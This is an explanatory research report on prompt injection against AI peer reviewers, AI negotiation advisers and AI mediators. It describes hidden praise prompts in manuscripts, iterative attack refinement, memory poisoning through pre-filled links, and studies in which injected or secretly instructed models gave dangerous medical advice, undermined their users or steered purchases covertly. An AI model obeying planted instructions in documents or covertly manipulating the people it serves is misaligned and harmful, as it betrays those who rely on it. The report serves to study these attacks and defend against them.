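Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) first reported the practice. Its reporters searched arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before peer review, and found 17 papers with requests for praise hidden in white or extremely small type. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science.

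Lin (2025) repeated the search in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* and found 18 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or among published papers, but calls the count of 18 a lower bound. An author can add hidden instructions to the copy that goes to reviewers and delete them before posting the paper publicly, so a search of public papers would miss them.

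Several of the 18 papers used identical sentences, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from each other. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the idea to a November 2024 Twitter post by Jonathan Lorraine and a paper by Rui Ye and others that December. Both described the trick to show that AI reviewers were vulnerable to it.

### The claim that the text was a trap

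One author, a KAIST professor, told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that he and his co-authors would withdraw their paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Another, a Waseda professor, defended the text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid AI reviews, so on this view the text could affect only reviewers who were breaking the rules.

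Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author. Teachers, for example, add a hidden instruction to an essay assignment telling the AI to mention Frankenstein and a banana, and then look for essays that do. All the prompts in the 18 papers favoured the author. They would also have made poor traps, since a glowing review doesn't prove that a machine wrote it, and an author who received one would have little reason to complain.

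ICML's *Publication Ethics* responds by comparing hidden instructions to bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The Waseda argument also leaves out the other authors, who are competing for places at the conference and may lose one to a paper with an inflated score.

Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice", because some authors may have copied the text naively. In the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an anonymous author said that a conference had rejected their paper over a hidden prompt, citing "scientific misconduct", although the conference's rules didn't explicitly ban such prompts. The author had added the prompt without telling the co-authors.

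### How far hidden text moves a score

Whether hidden instructions work depends heavily on the model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short passage that called the paper good and asked for high scores, and with a passage that asked for the opposite.

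With no added text, GPT-5-mini rated 54% of the papers as worth accepting. That rose to 100% with the favourable passage and fell to zero with the hostile one. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 94% and also moved to 100% and zero. Human reviewers had given favourable scores 43% of the time. Because Gemini already rated nearly every paper as worth accepting, the favourable passage could add little, and the hostile passage better shows how much the text controlled the ratings.

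Three of the ten models barely reacted to either passage. But they also gave more than half the papers scores that didn't exist on the review form, so they were probably bad at following instructions of any kind. Similarly, Qwen3-14B looked safe in the restaurant market because it rarely managed to make a payment.

Keuper put the added passage directly into the text the models received, but a passage hidden in a real paper first has to survive the conversion from PDF to text. In a separate test, ChatGPT and two PDF text extractors all picked up white and tiny type. Gemini's web service missed it, apparently because it reads an image of each page, as a person would.

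In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid prompts in the PDFs of 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and had five models review each paper three times. They copied the prompts from the manuscripts that Lin had found. They also tried an iterative attack, in which a second model read the review and rewrote the hidden text to get a better review, for up to three rounds. The table gives the average scores out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

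| Model | No hidden text | Best of four prompts from real papers | Best result after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

GPT-5 resisted best, but its results varied by prompt. Two of the four prompts included the well-known order to disregard earlier instructions, and they raised its scores by at most 0.2 points. The other two left that order out and had larger effects. One addressed the reader as a language model that should recommend acceptance, and it added 0.8 points. The other was the outline, which looks somewhat like a conference's own guidelines, and it added 1.2. This fits the claim by Ye and colleagues that models resist injection mostly by recognising familiar attacks.

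Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including the newest in these experiments, on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They altered the font inside each PDF so that a person saw a copyright notice where software read an instruction to write a positive review. They then measured what share of the papers each model had scored below 8 without the instruction rose to 8 or more with it. The share was 71% for Gemini-3-Flash and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, but under 2% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and between 0 and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the conference.

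These percentages overstate the effect on all submissions, because the lenient models had few low scores to raise. Gemini-3-Flash already gave 8 or more to 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers. It raised 63% of the rest, or about 8% of the total. The main test also used only one instruction, a well-known one, so GPT-5.4 might do worse against a less familiar request.

The instruction's placement and wording also matter. With Gemini-3-Flash, it worked best at the end of the paper, and repeating it didn't reliably help. However, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that some review systems cut long papers off before the conclusion, so they may miss an instruction placed at the end. The reviewer's request can also affect the result. In an informal test by Lin, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

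### Why the party being judged always has a way in

AI reviewers belong to a larger group of systems that use a language model as a judge. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots' answers, and schools can use them to grade essays. The judge's verdict is a function of two texts,

v = J(c, e)

where c is the criteria and e is the submission. The person being judged writes all of e, and the judge can't do its job without reading it. A shopping agent could limit itself to sellers it trusts, but a reviewer has to read whatever the author submits. The same is true of a mediator that receives evidence from both parties.

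A filter against self-praise wouldn't work either, because authors are supposed to explain why their method is new and better than its rivals. An author's instruction about which score to give is injection rather than this legitimate kind of persuasion.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without any injection. Li and colleagues report that Rui Ye and others found language models 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had already admitted. An author could therefore admit a few harmless weaknesses and expect the AI to list those instead of finding worse ones. This breaks no rule against hidden text, and authors are supposed to admit limitations anyway.

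*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) distinguishes attacks by a submission's author from attacks on the judge's own instructions. Attacks on the instructions were more effective by 15 percentage points on average, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). An author can't normally change those instructions, so the figure is more relevant to dishonest operators than to dishonest authors. But authors may not need access to the judge at all. The survey also describes short phrases that researchers found by experimenting on small models, which raised the scores given by large models regardless of the quality of the text they were attached to.

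Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, distinguish attacks on a model's verdict from attacks on the reasons it gives. In peer review, an author would want to influence both, since an editor may question a score of 9 accompanied by a list of serious flaws. The hidden outlines in three of the papers Lin examined would have supplied reasons to match a high score.

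Maloyan and Namiot recommend using several different models as judges and having them compare submissions instead of scoring each one alone. Comparison would at least stop a lenient model from giving every submission a 9. But it doesn't prevent prompt injection. Maloyan and colleagues attacked judges that compared two answers and found substantial weaknesses.

### The conferences' rules and their own hidden text

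ICML learned of the hidden prompts in 2025 after it had chosen its papers. It found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but kept those papers because the conference was about a week away, and reported the authors to its oversight committee. The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions, even if some co-authors didn't know. ICLR treats a hidden request for praise as attempted collusion. If the request leads to a positive AI review, ICLR also holds the reviewer responsible, since reviewers answer for whatever they submit.

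The organisers of ICML 2026 then used hidden text themselves. They had assigned some reviewers, all of whom had accepted this, to a policy that banned language models entirely. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they checked:

1. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF asking any language model to include both phrases in its review.
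3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

They found 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The method can miss many violations, since a reviewer who reworded the AI's text or knew about the trick could avoid detection. The true rate of AI use was therefore probably above 1%.

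In preliminary tests, most of the leading models obeyed a hidden instruction asking for two harmless phrases more than 80% of the time. Such an instruction looks like a formatting request. GPT-5.4 obeyed Li and colleagues' demand for praise on fewer than 2% of low-scoring papers. The two tests used different texts and perhaps different models, but the gap suggests that models have learned to refuse suspicious demands but not to ignore instructions in documents generally.

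NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hanover, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that converting a PDF to Word had made the text visible. He thought the authors had put it there and rejected their paper, but changed his mind when he found similar text in a second one. He also argued that organisers presume bad faith when they set such a trap, which damages the trust between them and reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said that researchers there had supported it overwhelmingly because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

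One of the telltale phrases The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS is "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. The NeurIPS organisers won't discuss their method, so outsiders can't tell whether it controls false accusations as carefully as ICML's method did.

Some conferences are also introducing official AI reviews. AAAI, another AI conference, began giving every paper an unscored AI review alongside the human ones for its 2026 meeting, Lin reports. NeurIPS is running a randomised trial in which some reviewers can consult a language model through the conference's software, according to its *AI Reviewing Experiment*. Organisers who run the AI can control how it reads a PDF and so keep out invisible text. But if every paper goes to the same model, authors who learn which one it is can test and refine their attacks on it in advance, as Zhou and colleagues did with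 their iterative attack.

### Noticing a biased score

A review score inflated by a hidden instruction looks the same as a sincere one, because there is no correct score to compare it with and honest reviewers often disagree. By contrast, when an agent sells a chair for less than the owner's minimum, the owner can see the mistake by comparing the price with the instructions.

An editor may not be able to tell from an AI review that the paper contained hidden instructions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports an experiment on 1,441 papers in which a hidden request for praise raised the average score by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The reviews covered almost exactly the same topics as those written without the request, in nearly the same vocabulary.

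Li and colleagues also counted the negative remarks in each review. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only about a tenth of the low-scoring papers received higher scores after the injection, but 39% received fewer negative remarks. An injection might therefore soften a review without changing its score, which would be even harder to spot. But the number of remarks varies by chance, so the 39% means little without the share of papers that received more negative remarks.

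Comparing reviewers can reveal larger effects. An AI's score for a paper is roughly

s = h + b + δ + noise

where h is what human reviewers would give, b is the model's usual leniency and δ is the effect of hidden text. One score can't separate these terms, but a conference can estimate b by comparing a model's scores with human scores over many papers. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.9 points more generous than people with no hidden text at all, and the best real prompt added another 1.9. An editor who saw Gemini score a paper two points above the human reviewers would have no reason to suspect the author, but a gap of four points would deserve a look.

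Having several reviewers also limits the damage. Suppose three people give a paper 5, 5 and 6, and an AI gives it 7, for an average of 5.75. If hidden text pushes the AI's score to 10, the average rises to 6.5, but the median stays at 5.5. On ICLR's scale, the higher average moves the paper from just below "borderline accept" to above it.

This protection depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If two of the four reviewers upload the same PDF to the same chatbot, the scores might be 5, 5, 7 and 7 without hidden text and 5, 5, 10 and 10 with it. The median then rises from 6 to 7.5, and the editor sees two apparently independent reviewers who agree that the paper is excellent.

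The editor can get a cleaner comparison by giving the same model two versions of the paper, one with the text extracted from the PDF and one with only the text visible on the page. Human opinion and the model's leniency are the same in both, so any difference beyond noise comes from the hidden text. Lin suggests a check that needs no reviews, in which software compares the extracted text with the text it recognises in an image of each page and flags any mismatch. This would catch white type and Li and colleagues' altered font, but it would miss an instruction in plain view.

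## An AI that advises one negotiator

A negotiator who asks an AI for help usually gets just one opinion and has to decide alone whether to follow it, whereas an editor can compare an AI's review with several human ones. An AI adviser can't make or accept an offer, so bad advice benefits the counterpart only if the negotiator acts on it. How much this protects the negotiator depends on how people respond to both good and bad advice.

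### The same AI as adviser, coach and delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared an adviser with a negotiating agent in the same bargaining game. It didn't test any attacks, but its results show how people use honest advice.

They recruited 324 people online to play in groups of three, and analysed the 243 whose whole group finished the session. Each player had coloured chips, and only they knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined without seeing each other's answer. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players received a bonus based on the value they gained.

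Each person played three games in random order, with a different form of AI help in each. All three forms ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose not to use the AI on any turn. Players could not see whether the others were using it.

| Form | What the AI did | What the player could do | Players who liked it best | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended an offer or an answer, with reasons | Accept, change or ignore the recommendation | 44% | +0.006 |
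| Coach | Commented on a move the player had drafted | Revise the move or keep it | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate (a negotiating agent) | Made the move itself | Read the reasons, but not stop the move | 19% | +0.084 |

The other 21% preferred no AI. The last column gives the change in a group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment.

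People liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but only the delegate seemed to raise the gains much. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it first looks. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect on groups significant, but when they correct for having made three comparisons, the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The adviser also took about ten seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left its user less time to think.

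In the adviser games, players asked the AI for help with 55% of their proposals and sent 71% of its recommendations unchanged. About 39% of all proposals therefore went out as the AI had written them, compared with 49% in the delegate games. When players edited a recommendation, they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it.

Zhu and colleagues call this editing and ignoring a "human filter", and in their game it probably cost the players money. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created about 20% more joint value than trades the players devised alone. But the AI was honest, and the players had no free conversation in which to plant an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would filter out bad advice more often than good advice.

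Players with a coach had to draft a move before they heard from the AI, and they were harder to influence. They changed 31% of their proposals after its feedback and kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline. The 96% seems to include turns when the coach agreed with them, so it overstates how firmly they resisted. Still, a person who has already formed a view is probably a better check on an AI than one who waits for its answer.

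### Following an attack through an adviser

Suppose Mara wants to rent premises for a café. She could pay up to $3,000 a month and doesn't know that similar premises nearby cost about $2,400. The landlord asks for $2,900 and emails her a 30-page draft lease. Near the end, he has added text that looks like the result of a market search and lists five invented leases at around $2,900. Mara gives the lease to her AI assistant and asks what she should offer.

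The landlord's message reaches Mara's assistant, but he can't talk to the assistant directly, which makes an attack harder to develop. Pungas developed his attack in the MIT competition by trying messages on other agents and reading their replies. The landlord sees only what Mara writes back, so if she offers $2,400, he can't tell whether the assistant ignored his text or Mara ignored the assistant's advice.

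But if Mara pastes the landlord's text into the chat, it arrives as part of her own message, under the user tag, and models learn to follow instructions under that tag. A negotiating agent would receive the same text directly from the landlord, and a careful developer could label it as his. Mara is also unlikely to notice the false passage before the assistant reads it, since she is using the assistant to avoid reading 30 pages.

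A filter may not spot it either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of professional emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authorisation the user had never given. The filter Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A landlord could use such a clause to claim that Mara's business partner had already agreed to the rent.

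**Prompt injection can change what an adviser recommends.** An adviser is no harder to fool than a negotiating agent, because the same model could be reading the same words. The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They added hidden text to the patient's message. Some of it tied a product to the patient's condition, and some cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a dangerous drug.

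The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without an attack. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question two turns later. In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues tried to get larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five.

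These attacks simulated malicious software that could rewrite the user's own message, an advantage the landlord lacks because his text would arrive inside a lease that Mara had identified as his. The models tested were also either small or 2025 flagships. However, text that a user pastes does become part of the user's message, and invented medical studies work much like invented rents.

An adviser that recognises an injection can still give skewed advice. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports more than 4,500 trials in which models recommended wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, one of which contained an injected promotion. The promoted brand's recommendation rate rose by 23 percentage points with GPT models, but fell by 18 points with Claude Sonnet and by 46 with Claude Opus.

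Marking a brand down is reasonable if the brand planted the text, but anyone can plant text that favours a brand. Mara's landlord could post a clumsy injection praising a rival's building, hoping her assistant would advise her against renting there. No one has reported this in a negotiation.

An adviser is clearly safer than an AI negotiator in this respect, because its answers go to Mara. If it reveals her $3,000 limit, it is telling someone who already knows. When GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake in the chair negotiations, it was writing to its opponent.

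The protection lasts only while the answer stays with her, and in EchoLeak, displaying an answer was enough to send data out. More simply, if the assistant writes its comments into a draft lease that both sides can edit, the landlord can read them. If Mara asks for a draft reply, an injection could get the model to mention that she might pay up to $3,000 for a longer lease. Unless she noticed and deleted that sentence, she would send the secret herself.

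**Mara decides whether to follow the advice.** A negotiating agent with authority to sign could already have committed her, but Mara can still ask a friend what shops rent for or wait a week. She would question advice to offer $3,500 because she can't afford it, but $2,850 looks sensible because it is below both her limit and the asking price. If she offers that and the landlord accepts, she overpays by $450 a month, or $5,400 a year.

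Mara is likely to notice if the assistant is wrong about something she already knows, such as her own budget. But she asked it about rents because she didn't know them, and the landlord aimed his attack at that answer.

### How often people notice hostile advice

In the experiment closest to this situation, almost nobody recognised the attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate with an AI's help. They attacked the AI through what it read, through its memory or through its tools. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the AI's recommendation. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Beforehand, 75% were confident that they could notice such risks.

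Technical experts often did worse than other people. Li and colleagues think these experts watched how the agent worked and paid too little attention to what it told them. Knowing how an AI works is also a poor substitute for knowing the subject it advises on, and a software expert may know little about hiring.

There is much less direct evidence from negotiation. In *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Voo (2025) had 43 people take part in a simulated corporate negotiation. Some bargained against an AI. Others bargained in pairs, each person with an assistant running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One assistant in each pair helped its user, and the other had secret instructions to undermine its user. The undermining assistant significantly reduced its users' success, and Voo reports that these users consistently failed to detect the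 deception.

Probably only ten people had the undermining assistant. Voo reports that 95.7% of the negotiations against the AI ended in agreement, which matches 22 out of 23. If 23 people negotiated against the AI, the other 20 would have formed ten pairs, with one undermining assistant in each. The result fits the larger studies, but the sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) also reports a small study, but this one recorded what participants did as well as what they noticed. Fifteen people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice on the last two. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none.

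People were more suspicious when they knew the subject. Many doubted the advice to leave the laptop unencrypted or turn off its screen lock. But they generally trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot said one program might catch what another missed, which matched what they already believed. The participants had no internet access to check the advice, and the researchers had told them that they were testing a new chatbot, which may have made them more willing to go along with it.

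### Steering people without their knowledge

Larger experiments measured how far a biased adviser can move people's choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated one good and three harmful options in hypothetical situations, talked to an AI, and rated the options again. In the financial situations, people who talked to an AI with a hidden aim shifted towards a harmful option in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for a neutral AI. The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

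About 87% of the people who used the manipulative AI in the financial situations still found it helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although Sabour and colleagues hadn't asked about one. Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics didn't increase the harmful shifts, but it more than doubled the share of people who mentioned such signs, to 29%.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular readers picked an e-book that they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

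| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

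The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged over all readers. Readers who noticed no bias score zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. When the AI hid its intent, fewer than 15% of readers reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

The covert adviser, which hid its intent, sold far fewer sponsored books than the open one, but still nearly twice as many as the search page. A counterpart who injects an adviser would probably accept a weaker effect in order to stay hidden, because a principal who discovers the manipulation may walk away from the deal.

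The labels hardly helped. When readers knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, the share who chose a sponsored one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Choosing a sponsored book isn't necessarily foolish, since it can be a good book, and Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored ones at random. When they revealed the purpose of the experiment, only about 5% of the readers whom the AI had tried to persuade gave up their book for the dollar, though few people would be as forgiving about $5,400 in rent.

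In both experiments, the researchers gave the AI its instructions and controlled it completely. A counterpart has to achieve the same effect through a lease or an email, and may fail. The results therefore apply only to the last step of an attack, after the injection has worked, and don't measure how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

### What the human check is worth

A person who reviews an AI's recommendations is a safeguard only to the extent that they reject bad advice more often than good. Even someone who rejects a third of the recommendations gives no protection if the rejections are unrelated to the quality of the advice.

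In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave measured how often people accept an AI's answers to reasoning questions. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants accepted the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was correct and about 80% of the time when it was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. If people treated negotiation advice the same way, they would reject about one in five bad recommendations and about one in fourteen good ones.

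People's overall performance changed when they were paid for correct answers or put under time pressure, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. A negotiator with money at stake may therefore be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment but still accept some of the AI's mistakes.

A difference between the tasks may explain why these figures seem to clash with the chip game, where players ignored or changed so much of the AI's honest advice. Players in the chip game could easily propose a trade of their own, and many preferred a smaller one. Someone who can't solve a logic puzzle has no answer of their own to use instead of the AI's. Mara would probably override the assistant on her budget, where she has a view of her own, and follow it on local rents, where she has none.

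Warnings can help if they come at the right moment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a separate program that reads a conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user to manipulative tactics. In an experiment with 150 people, people without the program followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. There was no significant reduction when the program gave the same warnings but also made people stop and think, or in any of the other versions tested.

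Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust an agent more, perhaps because a system that warns its users seems well guarded. They recommend warnings that interrupt the task and point to something the user can check quickly. A warning that all five rents came from the landlord's own document would show Mara what to check, while a general notice that AI can make mistakes would be nearly useless to her.

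### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

The landlord's false rents affect Mara's assistant only while the lease is in its context. Many assistants have a memory, a list of saved facts and preferences that the software adds to the context of later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to get themselves onto those lists, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

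It works like this:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link to an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a prompt already written into the web address.
2. A visitor clicks it. The assistant opens and receives the prompt as though the visitor had typed it.
3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first.
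4. If the assistant saves this, the software adds it to later conversations as one of the user's own preferences.

The user gets the summary she wanted and has little reason to look further.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in links that people had received by email. The companies were all legitimate businesses, in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts placed whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI.

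Unlike EchoLeak, these were attempts on real users by parties who wanted to profit. Microsoft counted the attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the preference, or whether anyone received worse advice. It gives an invented example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft also writes that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

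Documents and web pages can carry prompt injections, as links can. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) surveys research in which they caused an assistant to store false information, including a made-up fact about the user that came up again much later.

Planted memories are a greater danger to an adviser than to an agent that starts each sale with a blank context. Mara's adviser is probably the general assistant she also uses for recipes and tax questions, so a link she clicked while reading about coffee machines could affect what it tells her about a lease. Suppose a landlords' association had used such a link in the spring to plant a memory that it was the best source on local rents. When Mara asked in the autumn what to offer, the assistant might quote the association's figures. She could search the lease and every other document in the negotiation for hidden text and find nothing.

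She could find the saved preference in the assistant's list of memories, which most assistants let users view and edit. But she would first have to suspect the memory, and then realise that she never asked the assistant to trust the association. An entry that names a real organisation as a good source on rents looks like something she might have saved herself.

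## An AI that mediates between two sides

Mara's landlord hid his text in a lease because he had no other way to reach her assistant. An AI mediator would have asked him for his side, because it has to hear from both parties and write to both.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiments on prompt injection of AI mediators, though someone may have run or published one elsewhere. Concern about mediators is therefore based mostly on how they work, plus some measurements from similar systems.

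### Mediators that people have built

Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023), in *LLMediator*, described an experimental chat platform for small legal disputes, such as one over a camera that arrived broken. It uses GPT-4 in three ways, with less human control each time:

1. **Rewording.** When a party writes an angry message, GPT-4 offers a calmer version, and the party chooses which one to send.
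2. **Drafting.** A human mediator presses a button, and GPT-4 drafts a message to the parties. The mediator can edit it or ask for something different.
3. **Intervening.** A party asks for help, and GPT-4's message goes straight to both sides.

A party would gain little by attacking the first function, because it reads his own message and shows the result only to him. For the other two, GPT-4 receives a short instruction to stay neutral and guide the parties towards a settlement, followed by the ten latest messages in the chat. Either party can therefore put text directly into the prompt. Even without an injection, a party could push the other side's account out of the context by sending ten short messages in a row, if the platform let him. A human mediator checking a draft might notice the omission, but nobody checks when GPT-4 intervenes by itself.

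Westermann and colleagues tried the platform on invented disputes and didn't test any attacks. In one of their examples, GPT-4 strayed from neutrality without being attacked. The human mediator had told it to ask about the camera's model, value and condition, but its draft also told the seller that packaging was partly his responsibility. They point out that this could look like taking a side, and they want considerable study before anyone lets the model intervene alone.

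*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 written disputes. In blind comparisons, raters judged GPT-4o's messages at least as good as the human ones in 84% of cases. But neither the human writers nor the raters had mediation experience, and nobody in the disputes was trying to manipulate the mediator.

A human mediator often talks to each party alone before bringing them together, though busy mediators often skip this stage. Bergen and Kraus (2026) automated it in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, using four modules that all run on GPT-4o. One estimates the party's priorities and mood, another conducts the interview, a third (the critic) reviews each message before the party sees it, and the last writes a one-page report for the human mediator.

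Researchers tested an AI on 38 students preparing for a quarrel between roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator.

| Measure | AI | Human mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator, before and after (out of 5) | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone (out of 5) | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 |
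| Typical error in inferring the student's preferences | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Messages that affirmed the student's views | 36.6% | 18.9% |
| Change in how important the student rated the issues | +0.20 | −0.36 |

The AI agreed with people more than the human mediators did. Its users became slightly more attached to their demands, while the other students became more flexible. In a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to push back and made the critic stricter. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant.

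The critic rejects messages that are too long, repeat earlier phrases or contain more than one question, but Bergen and Kraus didn't design it to stop injection. Its instructions mention ethical boundaries in general but not planted instructions or leaked confidences. The report is also an attractive target because it lists a party's non-negotiable demands and where the party is flexible. A party who could influence the report could get a bluff recorded as a firm limit, and the human mediator reading it wouldn't have heard the interview.

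*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated disputes with more than two sides, using six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. Language models played all the parties. The study compared a simple AI mediator with one that looked for specific problems, such as anger or misunderstanding, before deciding whether to step in. The table shows how much agreement among the parties rose during the talks, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 30 conversations.

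| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Problem-seeking mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The problem-seeking mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When they were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than having no mediator, and Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is forming without help. If a mediator responds to trouble, a party can also influence when it speaks by staging an outburst.

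Such scores would be a poor way to detect an attack because they measure how much the parties agree, regardless of whose terms they agree on. If one party got the mediator to talk everyone else into accepting his terms, the score would rise.

### Why every party is a possible attacker

Suppose Tom, a builder, has billed Nora $12,000 for a kitchen, and she refuses to pay because the worktop has cracked. An AI mediator gives each of them a private session and runs a shared chat. Nora tells it in confidence that she would pay up to $9,000 to settle. Tom tells it that he would take $5,000 because he has wages to pay on Friday.

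The developer of a negotiating agent can tell it to obey the owner and not the buyer, but a mediator needs instructions from both its principals, Tom and Nora, and each can gain at the other's expense. Tom has the right to tell the mediator to reveal his own limit but not Nora's, although the two requests could be identical except for a name. The mediator therefore has to check whose information an instruction concerns as well as who gave it.

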